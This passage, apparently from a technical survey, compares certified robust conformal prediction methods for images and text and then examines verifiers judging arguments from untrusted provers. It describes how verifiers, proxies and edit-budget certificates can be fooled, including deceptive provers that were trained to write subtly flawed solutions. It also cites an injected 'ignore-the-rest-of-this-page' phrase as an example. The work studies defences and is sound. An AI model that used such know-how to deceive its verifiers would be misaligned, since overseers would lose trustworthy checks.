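| BinCP | N model runs (one certificate in total) | N model runs |
| RCP1 | 1 model run (one certificate in total) | 1 model run |

For a smoothing method, calibrating on 500 images takes as much computation as answering 500 queries, so a system that runs for long spends most of its computation on queries. A verifier can do nearly all of its computation during calibration instead. In the experiments of Jeary and colleagues, doing so increased the average prediction set size from 4.45 to 5.02 labels on CIFAR10 and from 22.5 to 23.7 on CIFAR100.

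The time that verification takes depends heavily on the network and the verifier. Jeary and colleagues report these times per image:

| Dataset | Verifier | Verification | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | α-CROWN | 0.5 s | 0.09 s |
| CIFAR100 | α-CROWN | 7.2 s | 0.09 s |
| TinyImageNet | CROWN | 0.2 s | 0.24 s |

VRCP-C would need nine hours to process the 4,500 CIFAR100 calibration images at 7.2 seconds each, but every query after that would take no longer than an ordinary one. At the same rate, VRCP-I would need ten hours to answer 5,000 queries. On TinyImageNet, the faster but looser verifier took slightly less time than smoothing.

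Smoothing is slow with large models. For ImageNet, Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a pipeline in which a 552-million-parameter diffusion model removes the noise and a 305-million-parameter vision transformer classifies the result. One pass takes about 0.03 seconds per image on an H100 processor, so RCP1 takes 33 seconds for 1,000 images. BinCP would take 71 minutes with 128 copies of each image, and 2 hours and 22 minutes with 256. If the time stays proportional to the number of copies, 2,000 copies would take over a minute per image.

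They also write that RCP1 on this large pipeline takes considerably less compute than BinCP on a ResNet. Their run times support this only when BinCP uses more than about 160 copies per image. The ResNet-50 took 2 hours and 52 minutes for 50,000 images with 1,000 copies each, or about 0.2 milliseconds per copy, so one pass through the large pipeline takes as long as about 160 passes through the ResNet. With 128 copies, BinCP on the ResNet would be slightly faster than RCP1 on the large pipeline.

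Zargarbashi and colleagues call the time for computing certificates negligible next to the time for running the model. For a user with a large network, BinCP therefore saves time mainly because it can work with about 150 copies where CAS needs thousands, not because it computes only a single certificate.

### Why the published figures can't be ranked

Putting CIFAR10 results from different papers side by side shows how misleading a ranking would be. All of these have a 90% target.

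| Method | Radius | Network | σ | Noisy copies | Labelled images for calibration and tuning | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSCP+ with PTT | 0.125 | ResNet-110, trained on noise | 0.25 | 256 | about 5,250 | 2.29 |
| RSCP+ with PTT | 0.125 | ResNet-110, trained on noise | 0.25 | 4,096 | about 5,250 | 1.82 |
| CAS | 0.12 | ResNet-110, trained on noise | 0.25 | 2,000 | 100 to 250 | 2.18 |
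| BinCP | 0.12 | ResNet-110, trained on noise | 0.25 | 2,000 | 100 to 250 | 1.95 |
| RCP1 | 0.12 | ResNet-110, trained on noise | 0.25 | 1 | about 205 | 2.65 |
| RSCP+ with PTT | 0.03 | convolutional, no noise in training | 0.06 | 1,024 | 4,500 | 8.36 |
| VRCP-I | 0.03 | convolutional, no noise in training | none | none | 4,500 | 4.45 |

RSCP+ with PTT averages 2.29 labels per set in the paper that proposed it and 8.36 in the paper that proposed VRCP. The second figure ought to be smaller, because it is for a radius a quarter as large and uses four times as many copies. The attack-to-noise ratio is 0.5 in both cases, so the certificate is equally strict, but the network is different. Jeary and colleagues trained theirs on ordinary images only, because they assumed that the defender gets a finished classifier and doesn't know the attack budget in advance. That assumption is reasonable, but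 it puts smoothing at a disadvantage. They also found that PTT's results depended on which labelled images it used for tuning. It still gave trivial sets in many of the 50 random splits, so 8.36 is an average over both good and useless runs.

Whether BinCP or RSCP+ gives smaller sets depends on how many labelled images the user has and on who chooses the noise. In the table, RSCP+ with PTT and 4,096 copies has smaller sets than BinCP, and it would still have smaller sets with 2,048 copies, at 1.87 labels. But Zargarbashi and Bojchevski reran it with about 380 labelled images, 200 of them for tuning, because they consider more than 5,000 unrealistic. They also added a tiny random number to each score to break ties. In their rerun, BinCP had the smaller sets. BinCP can also reach 1.67 labels at a radius of 0.12 if the defender uses σ = 0.12.

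The claims about verifiers need the same care. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski write that their sets are less than half the size of VRCP's at the same radius, and they give the radius for the 4.45-label result as 0.02. The table of Jeary and colleagues lists 0.03, though a figure in the same paper uses 0.02. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski also say that BinCP can match that set size at more than 20 times the radius. They attribute this to σ = 0.12, but their own results with the adaptive score at that σ are trivial at radii of 0.37 and above. The claim holds at σ = 0.5, where BinCP averages 4.29 labels at a radius of 0.75, which is 25 times 0.03.

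The networks differ here too, since BinCP ran on a larger one trained on noise, but that seems too small a difference to explain the whole gap in robust set size. Ordinary sets averaged 1.72 labels on the network of Jeary and colleagues and 1.41 in the CAS experiments, while the robust sets differ by much more. For Euclidean attacks on images, smoothing probably gives smaller sets when the owner can train on noise. This advantage doesn't carry over to per-pixel limits, which VRCP handles directly.

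Zargarbashi and colleagues likewise report that RCP1 gives smaller sets than both verifiers and Lipschitz networks at small radii, while running the model only once per input. They took the published figures for the other two methods and ran RCP1 on a fine-tuned vision transformer with 97.9% accuracy. The comparison shows what a user can get by combining RCP1 with a strong model that a verifier couldn't handle, but not that the RCP1 certificate is tighter. The best CIFAR-10 average that Massena and colleagues report for their Lipschitz network, 1.72 labels, is also hard to compare with other methods' results, because they built and trained the network for their method.

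The papers also report set sizes for different kinds of images. Jeary and colleagues use attacked images, while the RCP1 results are for clean ones. In the CAS experiments, sets were slightly larger for attacked images, so this probably has little effect on the comparison.

Zargarbashi and colleagues say that they don't expect RCP1 to beat BinCP when the number of samples is unlimited, and that it matches BinCP run with about 64 to 128 copies. The table of radii supports this, with 2.39 labels for BinCP and 4.18 for RCP1 at a radius of 0.25 and σ = 0.25. BinCP is the better choice for a user who can run the model 2,000 times per image. For a user limited to one run, the choice between RCP1, a Lipschitz network and a verifier that runs during calibration depends mainly on whether the user can retrain the model and what kind of attack to expect.

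## What does a weaker promise save?

The guarantees so far hold for every perturbation in the ball, which makes the sets large or the computation slow. Some newer methods weaken the guarantee to get smaller sets or fewer model runs. One covers random perturbations, and another covers a single attack at a single strength. A method from 2026 still covers every perturbation but allows a small average rate of mistakes.

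### Covering most perturbations

Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, replace the worst perturbation with a random one. A set-valued rule C has probabilistically robust coverage if

P[ Y ∈ C(X + δ) ] ≥ 1 − α,

where δ is a random perturbation of length at most r, independent of the image and its label. The probability is an average over images and perturbations together, whereas robust coverage requires the label to survive every perturbation.

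Suppose 1% of the perturbations around each image push the true label out of the prediction set. Probabilistic coverage is then 99%, but an attacker who can find those perturbations reduces coverage to zero. The weaker guarantee does not apply to perturbations that someone chooses after seeing the image.

The method, aPRCP, computes a quantile of quantiles. The user picks a number s between 0 and α.

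1. Add random perturbations to each calibration image (128 in most of the experiments) and score each copy with the true label.
2. For each image, record the score that a share (1 − α)/(1 − α + s) of its copies do not exceed.
3. Take as the threshold the value that a share 1 − α + s of these recorded scores do not exceed.
4. Score each new input once and keep every label at or below the threshold.

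With α = 0.1 and s = 0.05, the threshold covers at least 94.7% of the perturbations for at least 95% of the images. The product of the two shares is 90%. These figures assume exact quantiles, and a finite sample adds an error proportional to one over the square root of the sample size.

A simpler method also meets the definition. A user could add one random perturbation to each calibration image and run ordinary conformal prediction, because the perturbed examples are exchangeable with a randomly perturbed test example. Using the two quantiles adds the claim that most images each keep their label under most perturbations.

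With s = 0, step 2 in theory accounts for all perturbations, which brings back the worst case. In practice, it takes the highest score among 128 random perturbations, which are a poor way to find attacks. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, so a random perturbation of length 0.125 typically moves it only about 0.002 in the direction of any given attack.

A second theorem allows the distribution of perturbations at test time to differ by up to d. The user adds d to the share in step 2, which can't exceed 100%, so d can be at most 0.1 for a 90% target. This allows a moderate change in the kind of noise, but an attacker who always picks the most harmful perturbation differs from random noise by much more than 0.1.

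Ghosh and colleagues tested aPRCP with a radius of 0.125 on the CIFAR datasets and 0.25 on ImageNet. Under random perturbations, RSCP with the adaptive score produced sets averaging about 30 labels on CIFAR100 and 60 on ImageNet. The aPRCP sets had about 20 fewer labels on each, with coverage close to 90%, and each query needed only one model run. Most of the difference in size comes from RSCP's stronger guarantee, which covers worst-case perturbations.

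They also attacked networks that had been trained on noisy images. The coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell below 80%, while that of aPRCP stayed within about two points of the 90% target. No theorem guarantees this coverage under attack. The random perturbations may have contributed little, because enlarging the calibration radius from 0.125 to 1.0 hardly changed the results. Most of the protection probably came from step 3, which sets a stricter target than 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction with a stricter target might have done about as well.

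### Calibrating on attacked images

Qian and Xing attack the calibration images as well as the test images. They use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the model's error once and moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the error. The threshold is the usual quantile of the attacked calibration scores. If the test attacker uses the same method at the same strength, the attacked calibration and test examples are exchangeable, so the ordinary coverage guarantee holds.

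VRCP-C also calibrates on raised scores, but it uses a verifier's upper bound on the worst score in the ball. An attack gives only a lower bound on that score, so the threshold from attacked images accounts for that attack, but a stronger one within the same ball can push coverage below the promised level.

The theory concerns small attacks and smooth scores. For a given test attack, it predicts that coverage rises with the strength of the calibration attack. A stronger calibration attack raises the threshold, and a stronger test attack raises the test scores, so coverage depends on which of the two rises more. The experiments mostly agree. These are coverage rates on CIFAR10 for a vision transformer whose training included attacks of 4/255 per pixel:

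| Calibration attack | Test 2/255 | Test 8/255 | Test 10/255 | Test 14/255 | Test 16/255 | Test 22/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 89.4% | 86.1% | – | – |
| 16/255 | – | – | 93.7% | 91.9% | 90.6% | 86.6% |

Calibrating at 8/255 keeps coverage between 88% and 92% for test attacks from 6/255 to 11/255. Calibrating at 16/255 keeps coverage in the same range for test attacks from 14/255 to 20/255, and raises the average set size from about 4.4 labels to 5.3.

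When the test attack is stronger than the calibration attack, coverage drops below the target by an amount that depends on the data. On TinyImageNet, with the same training and a calibration attack of 8/255, coverage was 90.2% when the test attack was also 8/255 and 79.4% when it was 14/255.

Coverage can fall when the test attack is weaker than the one used for calibration. For a CIFAR10 network trained on attacks of 12/255 and calibrated at 8/255, coverage was 90.0% against test attacks of 8/255 but 70.7% at 2/255. A likely explanation is that a network trained on strong single-step attacks learns to recognise the pattern they leave and uses it to find the right label. The prediction sets averaged about 1.1 labels at 8/255, against 8.0 for a network trained on clean images, which also suggests that the network had learned this particular attack rather than become robust.

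All the experiments used FGSM with a per-pixel limit, while the proofs assume Euclidean perturbations. None tested multi-step attacks, which search the same ball more thoroughly and usually find more damaging images. Qian and Xing mention that RSCP lost coverage in a preliminary test with an attack of 8/255 on CIFAR100. That attack has a Euclidean length of about 1.7, roughly 14 times the radius in RSCP's published CIFAR experiments. If Qian and Xing kept the published radius, the attack was far outside the ball that RSCP covers.

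The method requires one gradient calculation per calibration image and no extra computation at test time. Its guarantee holds only against an attacker who behaves exactly as the calibration attack did.

### Approving inputs with a cheap proxy

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* still considers the worst perturbation in the ball but gives up certainty about each input. Its method, ProxC, either approves a single label or abstains. It starts from the standard smoothing certificate, which runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an image and approves the majority label only if no perturbation in the ball could change it. In the ImageNet experiments, the standard certificate takes 2,000 model runs per image, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it.

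ProxC replaces the 1,950 runs with one. It adds noise to the image once and approves the label if the model's confidence on that copy exceeds a threshold λ. Such a rule sometimes approves a label that an attack has changed. The paper calls this a false approval and bounds its probability:

P[ the attack changed the prediction, and the proxy approved it ] ≤ α.

Calibration needs a few hundred clean, unlabeled images. The defender runs the full certificate on each one, then checks which of the rejected images the proxy would approve after adding noise. The defender picks the lowest λ that keeps these approvals within a limit. For α = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the limit is about 2.7% of all calibration images rather than 5%, because an attack can raise the rate. With 500 images, the proxy may approve at most 12 that the full certificate rejects.

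On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 at this radius, the results were:

| | Full smoothing | ProxC alone | ProxC with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs approved | 70.1% | 56.1% | 72.4% |
| Model runs for the approval | 1,950 | 1 | 779 |
| Model runs in total | 2,000 | 51 | 829 |
| Guarantee | each input | average | average |

ProxC alone is 39 times as fast end to end, or 1,950 times as fast if you don't count the 50 runs that choose the label. The share of images that were both approved and correctly classified fell from 56.1% to 48.5%. LipNeXt reaches 41.2% at about the same radius in a single run, with a guarantee for each input.

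With the fallback, the defender runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input. The approval rate is then 2.3 percentage points higher than with full smoothing, and the extra approvals are inputs that the full certificate would have rejected.

The weaker promise saves less as the radius grows. At r = 0.5, ProxC approved 29.0% of inputs and full smoothing approved 54.7%. At r = 0.75, ProxC approved none and full smoothing approved 45.5%. The permitted rate during calibration falls to about 0.08% at that radius, so the defender would need about 1,200 calibration images to approve any input. Sampling heavily during calibration also helps. With 20,000 noisy copies per calibration image, a larger pipeline built on a vision transformer approved 38.9% of inputs at r = 0.75, and approving each new input still took only one run.

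A variant that needs less compute, ProxC-A, uses the same noisy copy to choose and approve the label, so it needs one run in total and no full certificate during calibration. Its guarantee covers a randomized prediction, which can change when a user submits the same image again.

### Why the average holds for every perturbation

The defender never sees the clean image behind a received one, but the proof can still use it.

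1. If the full certificate would approve the clean image, no perturbation in the ball can change its prediction. False approvals can therefore come only from clean images that the certificate would reject. The attacker can't change which images those are.
2. The clean image is exchangeable with the calibration images. Without an attack, the probability that an input is one of those images and the proxy approves it is therefore at most 2.7%.
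3. The smoothing bound limits how far any perturbation in the ball can raise the probability that the proxy approves a particular image. As in robust risk control, the average over images can then rise from 2.7% to at most 5%.

The attacker may choose the most harmful perturbation for each image separately, because step 3 holds for every allowed perturbation. The defender must draw the noise after the attacker has chosen, as with other methods that add noise once.

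The third step assumes that approval depends only on the noisy image. This is true if the proxy checks the model's highest confidence in any label, as in the paper's first example. But the published algorithm checks the confidence in the label that won the vote, and an attack can change that label. Suppose label A narrowly wins the vote on a clean image with low confidence on each noisy copy, while the copies classified as B have high confidence. Calibration records no approval for A. If an attack changes the winner to B, the proxy frequently approves, and calibration did not count those approvals. Checking the highest confidence in both stages would fix this problem.

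The gap did not appear in the measured rates. When the researchers attacked CIFAR-10 images with a method designed for smoothed classifiers, false approvals averaged 0.7% at r = 0.12 and 0.3% at r = 0.25, both below the 5% limit.

### Why it gives no assurance about one input

A proxy that always approves the wrong label on 5% of images and never on the rest satisfies the weaker guarantee. Approval is worthless for images in the first group, and the user can't tell from the output which images those are. The full certificate holds for each image, apart from a small chance of sampling error.

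The 5% limit is also a share of all inputs, not of approved ones. If a proxy approved only 10% of inputs, half of its approvals could be false without exceeding the limit. In the ImageNet result, the 2.3% of inputs that the full certificate would have rejected make up about 4% of the approvals. Not all of these are real failures, because the certificate also rejects some images that no attack can change.

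The mistakes are concentrated in certain classes and near the threshold. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.12, the full certificate did not support about 6% of all approvals, but the figure was 12% for cats and deer. Inputs that scored just above the threshold were also much riskier than those with the highest scores. A separate threshold for each class would even out the differences between classes but would require more calibration images.

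An attacker who chooses which images to send can exploit this, much as Hu and Su's attacker did by targeting the least confident questions. At r = 0.14, the full certificate rejects about 30% of ImageNet images. If an attacker sends only those, a limit of 5% over all inputs allows false approvals on about 17% of them, and a more careful selection could raise the rate. The guarantee assumes that the clean images come from the same source as the calibration images, so it does not cover this attacker.

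The paper suggests using ProxC where a bounded error rate is acceptable, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the compute-intensive full certificate. The fallback doesn't make ProxC safe for single high-stakes decisions, because it runs the full certificate only on inputs the proxy rejects and leaves every false approval uncorrected.

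## Can a perturbation budget be stated for text?

A perturbation budget limits a distance for images, but for text it usually limits the number of edits. Randomized smoothing can certify robustness to a given number of edits, typically between two and eight words per document in published tests. A budget based on meaning would be more useful but much harder to certify.

### Counting edits

An attacker can substitute, insert or delete a token (a word or part of a word). The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of these operations that turns one into the other. A budget of r edits allows every text within edit distance r of the original, and a defender can also set a separate limit for each operation.

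How much change a budget allows depends on the unit it counts. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) counts words separated by spaces, so a misspelled word is one substitution, however many of its letters are wrong. A missing space counts as two edits, because it replaces one word with the merged word and deletes the next. Any string without spaces counts as one word, so an attacker could fit "ignore-the-rest-of-this-page" into a budget of one. The certificates below still hold then, because they allow any replacement token.

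### Documents as lists of zeros and ones

The CAS method of Zargarbashi and colleagues covers a simple kind of text. In their dataset of linked documents, each document is represented as a list of zeros and ones showing which words from a fixed vocabulary it contains. The method sets one budget for adding words (changing zeros to ones) and another for removing them (changing ones to zeros).

In training, the noise removed each word in a document with probability 60% and added each absent vocabulary word with probability 1%. The second rate has to be low because, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words, even 1% adds about 30 words that weren't in the document.

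This representation ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same representation. Zargarbashi and colleagues also describe noise for lists whose entries can take many values. Such a list could hold one word per position, but its length is fixed, so no word can be inserted.

### A certificate from masking

For running text, the defender can mask tokens instead of replacing them with random ones. Suppose the defender masks each token of a text x independently with probability p and asks a model for a yes-or-no verdict on what remains. Let V(x) be the probability of a yes over the random masks. An attacker substitutes k tokens in x to make x′.

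1. Apply the same random mask to both texts.
2. With probability pᵏ, the mask hides all k changed positions. The masked texts are then identical, and so are the verdicts.
3. The verdicts can differ only in the remaining cases, which have probability 1 − pᵏ.

Hence

|V(x′) − V(x)| ≤ 1 − pᵏ.

The bound holds for any model and any choice of replacement words. With p = 0.9 and a clean probability of 0.95, it gives:

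| Substitutions | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed probability of a yes | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

A majority verdict therefore survives five substitutions. The bound guarantees nothing at 29 or more substitutions. Increasing the masking rate to p = 0.99 would keep the probability above 0.76 after 20 substitutions, but the model would then receive only one word in a hundred.

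This certificate can be used with the conformal methods for images, but it leaves less margin below 100% coverage. RCP1, the one-copy method of Zargarbashi and colleagues, accepts any certificate for yes-or-no functions. With this certificate, it would have to raise the nominal coverage level by 1 − pᵏ for k substitutions. With p = 0.9 and a 90% target, a single substitution raises the level to 100%, which only the trivial set can reach. With p = 0.95, two substitutions require a level of 99.75% and at least 399 calibration examples, and three would require a level above 100%.

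BinCP works better because it instead lowers the share of copies that must pass. If that share starts at 0.9 and p is also 0.9, three substitutions lower it to 0.63, which can still exclude labels. Twenty substitutions lower it to 0.02, so almost any label would stay in the set.

### What the reader loses

A certificate is useful only if the model can still classify a text with most of its words missing. Huang and colleagues tested this by further training RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on damaged texts. They compared RanMASK, an earlier method that masks a fixed share of the words, with their own CERT-ED, which deletes words at random. The radius is the number of edits that provably can't change the model's answer. RanMASK's radius covers only substitutions, while CERT-ED's also covers insertions and deletions.

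| Task | Average words | Share hidden | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, masking | Accuracy, deletion | Median radius, masking / deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 2 / 2 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 86.9% | 88.3% | 2 / 2 |
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 6 / 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 6 / 6 |
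| Satirical news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 90.1% | 92.1% | 7 / 8 |

Hiding nine words in ten barely affects spam detection, probably because signs of spam occur throughout a message. Hiding words does the most harm when classifying film reviews. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment can depend on single words such as "not".

Masking would probably impair argument checking far more. With 90% masking, a particular word is visible in 10% of the copies, two particular words together in 1%, and three in 0.1%. If a proof fails because line 8 misuses a definition from line 2, hardly any copies show both the definition and its misuse. A stronger model can predict missing words from context, but a flawed argument may differ from a sound one only in a missing word.

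A stronger model wouldn't raise the ceiling on the radius either. When the attacker can use any mix of edits, a majority verdict is guaranteed only if pʳ is above one half, even if the model is right on every damaged copy. At a 90% deletion rate, that allows at most six edits, and the median spam message and the median LUN article already reach this limit. Each certificate also took 5,000 model runs, which would be expensive with a large language model.

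### Insertions and deletions

Inserting a single word invalidates a masking certificate, because the masked texts then have different lengths and never match. *RS-Del* (2023), from the same research group, therefore deletes random tokens and closes the gaps. If the deletions remove every word that an attacker added, the remaining text could also have come from deleting words from the original.

Suppose x′ is x with r added words. Then

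V(x′) = pʳ × V(x) + (1 − pʳ) × W,

where W is the probability of a yes when at least one added word survives. W can be anything from 0 to 1.

The defender has x′ and wants to bound V(x), the probability of a yes on the original text x, so reversing an insertion means considering deletions from x′. Suppose V(x′) is 0.95 and p is 0.9, which makes p³ 0.729. If the attacker added three words, V(x) must be at least (0.95 − 0.271)/0.729, or 0.93. If the attacker removed three words, the defender has never seen them, and V(x) could be as low as 0.729 × 0.95, or 0.69.

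The allowance needed can therefore differ greatly between attacks with the same number of edits. For a received text with a 95% yes rate and p = 0.9, the formulas in CERT-ED guarantee the majority verdict against 21 insertions but against only six deletions or five substitutions.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* applies ProxC, its one-copy proxy certificate, to short news items from AG-News with a RoBERTa classifier. The full certificate approved 89.3% of the texts and ProxC 70.7% for a budget of one edit. These figures fell to 61.8% and 23.9% for three edits, and to 14.6% and 4.5% for five.

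The paper presents the ProxC figures as protection against insertions, the only operation that it could certify effectively. However, its formula appears to have the direction reversed, because it assumes that r insertions can multiply the rate of false approvals by at most 1/pʳ, which is true of deletions. Suppose a proxy approves a text exactly when it contains the word "zebra", which no clean text does. The false approval rate is zero until an attacker inserts "zebra". At p = 0.9, the word then survives in 10% of the copies, so the rate can rise to 10%, twice the permitted 5%.

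The mix-up probably comes from the theorem in CERT-ED, which counts the edits needed to turn the second text back into the first. The published ProxC guarantee for text should therefore hold against an attacker who deletes words, but not against one who inserts them. The ProxC paper's attack tests used CIFAR-10 images, so they couldn't have revealed this.

### Longer texts

With a fixed deletion rate, the ceiling on substitutions is the same for a paragraph and a book. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate with the length of the text. Above a minimum rate, it deletes each word of an n-word text with probability 1 − m/n, so about m words remain whatever the length. If m is 23, the deletion rate is 90% for a text of 230 words and 97.7% for one of 1,000 words, and the ceiling rises from 6 substitutions to 29.

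Insertions and deletions change the length, so the original and altered texts have different deletion rates and the simple formula no longer applies. AdaptDel instead computes the worst case by solving a knapsack problem over the ways a model's answers could be distributed among the possible thinned texts.

Compared with a fixed rate, the method increased the average certified radius by more than 50% across four datasets and lost at most two percentage points of accuracy. Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In the CERT-ED results, each extra edit multiplied the number of covered texts by one million to 20 million, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only four or five more edits.

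Adapting the rate does not remove the trade-off. To certify robustness to substitutions in a share f of the words of a long text, the defender can leave at most about 0.69/f words visible, because pʳ has to stay above one half. The model therefore has to predict from about seven randomly chosen words if an attacker may replace a tenth of the words, and from one or two if the attacker may replace half.

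### Paraphrase

Edit distance is a poor measure of meaning. "The committee rejected the proposal" and "The proposal was rejected by the committee" mean the same thing but are four word edits apart, while inserting the single word "never" before "rejected" reverses the meaning. A certificate for one edit therefore forces the model to give the same answer to a sentence and its negation, and the definition of robust coverage counts the original label as correct for both. AdaptDel acknowledges that edit distance is "still a syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

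A budget for paraphrase would include every text with the same meaning as the original. These texts can differ in length, word order and almost every word, and no short list of operations generates them all. Some earlier certificates cover only attacks that swap words for listed synonyms. A program can search the set of texts these swaps produce, but the set leaves out rewrites that reorder a sentence or add words.

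Another approach measures distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words. A small distance in that space need not correspond to any allowed edit. CERT-ED (Huang et al.) examined one such method, Text-CRS, and found that its certificates covered zero edits for any text longer than two words.

A defender could instead have a language model write paraphrases and test those. If none of 100 random rewrites changes the verdict, the defender can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 3% of that model's rewrites would change it. This bound does not cover rewrites that the model would not produce. Like the random perturbations Ghosh and colleagues used for images, random paraphrases give little protection against an attacker who searches. If one rewrite in 10,000 changes the verdict, a sample of 100 will contain no such rewrite 99% of the time, while an attacker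 who tries 50,000 will almost certainly find one.

The remaining option is to have a second model judge whether two texts mean the same thing, and to define the budget as every altered text that it accepts. The defender then has to bound the verifier's score over all accepted texts, which sampling can't do. The judge can also make errors, so an attacker can look for a text that it accepts even though the meaning has changed, and the guarantee doesn't cover genuine paraphrases that it rejects. At test time the defender has only the altered text, and would have to consider every original that the judge might match with it.

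### Where an edit budget fits

Edit budgets suit typing and scanning errors, which affect a few words and rarely change what a reader understands. If a scanner misreads 2% of the words, a 250-word page has about five errors. When the calibration pages have the same kind and rate of errors, ordinary conformal prediction already allows for them. The budget adds protection when new scans are somewhat worse or when the errors fall on the words that most affect the model's output.

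They also suit limited tampering. In one CERT-ED example, an attack program changed an unprotected model's verdict on a spam email by inserting two words. The smoothed model's certificate covered three edits, so those two insertions could not change its verdict. But a spammer writes the whole message and has no reason to stop at two words, and the same is true of anyone who writes an argument from scratch.

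A budget is more realistic for a web page with a comment field, because the form limits the comment's length and someone else wrote the rest of the page. If the field accepts at most 20 words, the attacker can make at most 20 insertions. At a 90% deletion rate, a verdict that holds on 95% of the thinned copies is safe against all 20 insertions, whether the added words are scattered or form one sentence.

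## Why does no such budget describe a prover that writes its own argument?

A prover is a person or model that argues for a claim. Unlike someone who comments on a web page, a prover writes the entire text. The verifier is the model that judges the argument, and is unrelated to the neural network verifiers that bound a classifier's outputs. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) describes the verifier as trusted but short of computing power, and provers as powerful but untrusted.

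### A verifier that can abstain

The verifier takes a problem x, a claimed answer a and an argument z, and outputs a probability v that the claim is correct. Each candidate label's score is one minus its probability, so "correct" scores 1 − v and "incorrect" scores v. If the conformal threshold is 0.80, the verifier accepts the claim (returns only "correct") when v is above 0.80 and rejects it (returns only "incorrect") when v is below 0.20. In between, it returns both labels, which amounts to abstaining.

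Ordinary conformal prediction works here as long as the calibration arguments and the later ones come from the same prover, writing in the same way. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) relies on this kind of assumption to combine the ratings of several language-model judges into one interval. "Robust" refers to disagreement between judges, and the guarantee doesn't cover an author who writes to please them. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that an attack procedure that ignores the defender's model is just another distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample. If the prover studies the verifier before writing, its arguments may no longer resemble the calibration ones.

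The theory of interactive proofs sets a higher standard. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls a verifier complete if some prover can always convince it of a true claim, and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) requires soundness only against provers from the same family of models as the honest one. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) requires soundness for every possible solution text. A robust conformal guarantee would also have to hold for every text, but it could allow failures on a small share of problems.

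### No clean original

Robust coverage compares the received input with a clean one from the same source as the calibration data. Gilmer and colleagues asked how often real attackers start from such an input. They sorted attackers by what the attacker may submit, from changes that nobody can see, to changes that preserve the content, to any input at all. They found no convincing real case that required invisible changes, although most research on defences studied small perturbations. A spammer's only constraint is that the email still delivers the advertisement, and a prover has roughly the same constraint, which is that its argument still makes the claim.

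A defender could define the original input as the argument an honest prover would have written for the same claim. This is at least coherent for true claims, but two sound proofs of one theorem may share hardly any words. They can differ by hundreds of edits, far more than published certificates for text typically cover. A false claim has no sound argument. The closest substitute is an honest mistake, and a prover who wants to deceive has no reason to write something close to one.

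Even where an original exists, changes that preserve the content can exceed any useful radius. Gilmer and colleagues took the best-defended classifier of handwritten digits at the time and altered only the background pixels. People could still read the digits, but the defence failed completely. A ball large enough to contain these changes would also have contained images of other digits. Drawing a random line across the image also caused errors, after a median of six attempts.

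### Which label has to survive

A verdict of "correct" can refer to the argument or to the answer.

If the verdict is about the argument's validity, changing a single character can change the correct verdict. A proof may correctly go from x² − 5x + 6 = 0 to (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0, but the step is wrong if the first minus sign in the brackets becomes a plus. A certificate for one edit would force the same verdict on both versions, as it would for a sentence and its negation, so a verifier that noticed the error would count as having failed.

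A good verifier needs the opposite of this stability. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies verifiers that judge whether each step of a solution follows from the steps before it. In one of its methods, the training data contain every correct solution to a problem, along with negative examples that match a correct solution up to some point and then take one wrong step. The verifier therefore has to learn to separate texts that differ in a single step.

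Deceptive provers also tend to produce such near misses. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write convincing wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. In later rounds, they were mostly sound, with a subtle flaw such as a sentence wrongly translated into an equation. A verifier built to ignore small edits would be weakest against these later solutions.

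If the verdict refers only to the answer, rewriting the argument can't change the label, so this assumption of the threat model holds. Kirchner and colleagues and Kim and Lee both define correctness this way, which lets a program mark the solutions but also counts faulty reasoning as correct when it happens to reach the right answer. However, the perturbation set then includes all the text that fits into the verifier's input, and no small radius describes it.

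### Calibrating on each problem's worst argument

An unlimited choice of arguments doesn't by itself rule out a guarantee. The prover controls the argument, but if someone else chooses the problems and claims, these can remain exchangeable. For calibration problem i, with claim aᵢ and true label yᵢ, define

Tᵢ = max s(xᵢ, aᵢ, z, yᵢ), where the maximum runs over all arguments z.

This is the calibration-time procedure for images, except that the worst case is taken over all text instead of over a ball. The threshold is again the k-th smallest Tᵢ, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, and the same proof shows that coverage is at least 1 − α whatever the prover writes.

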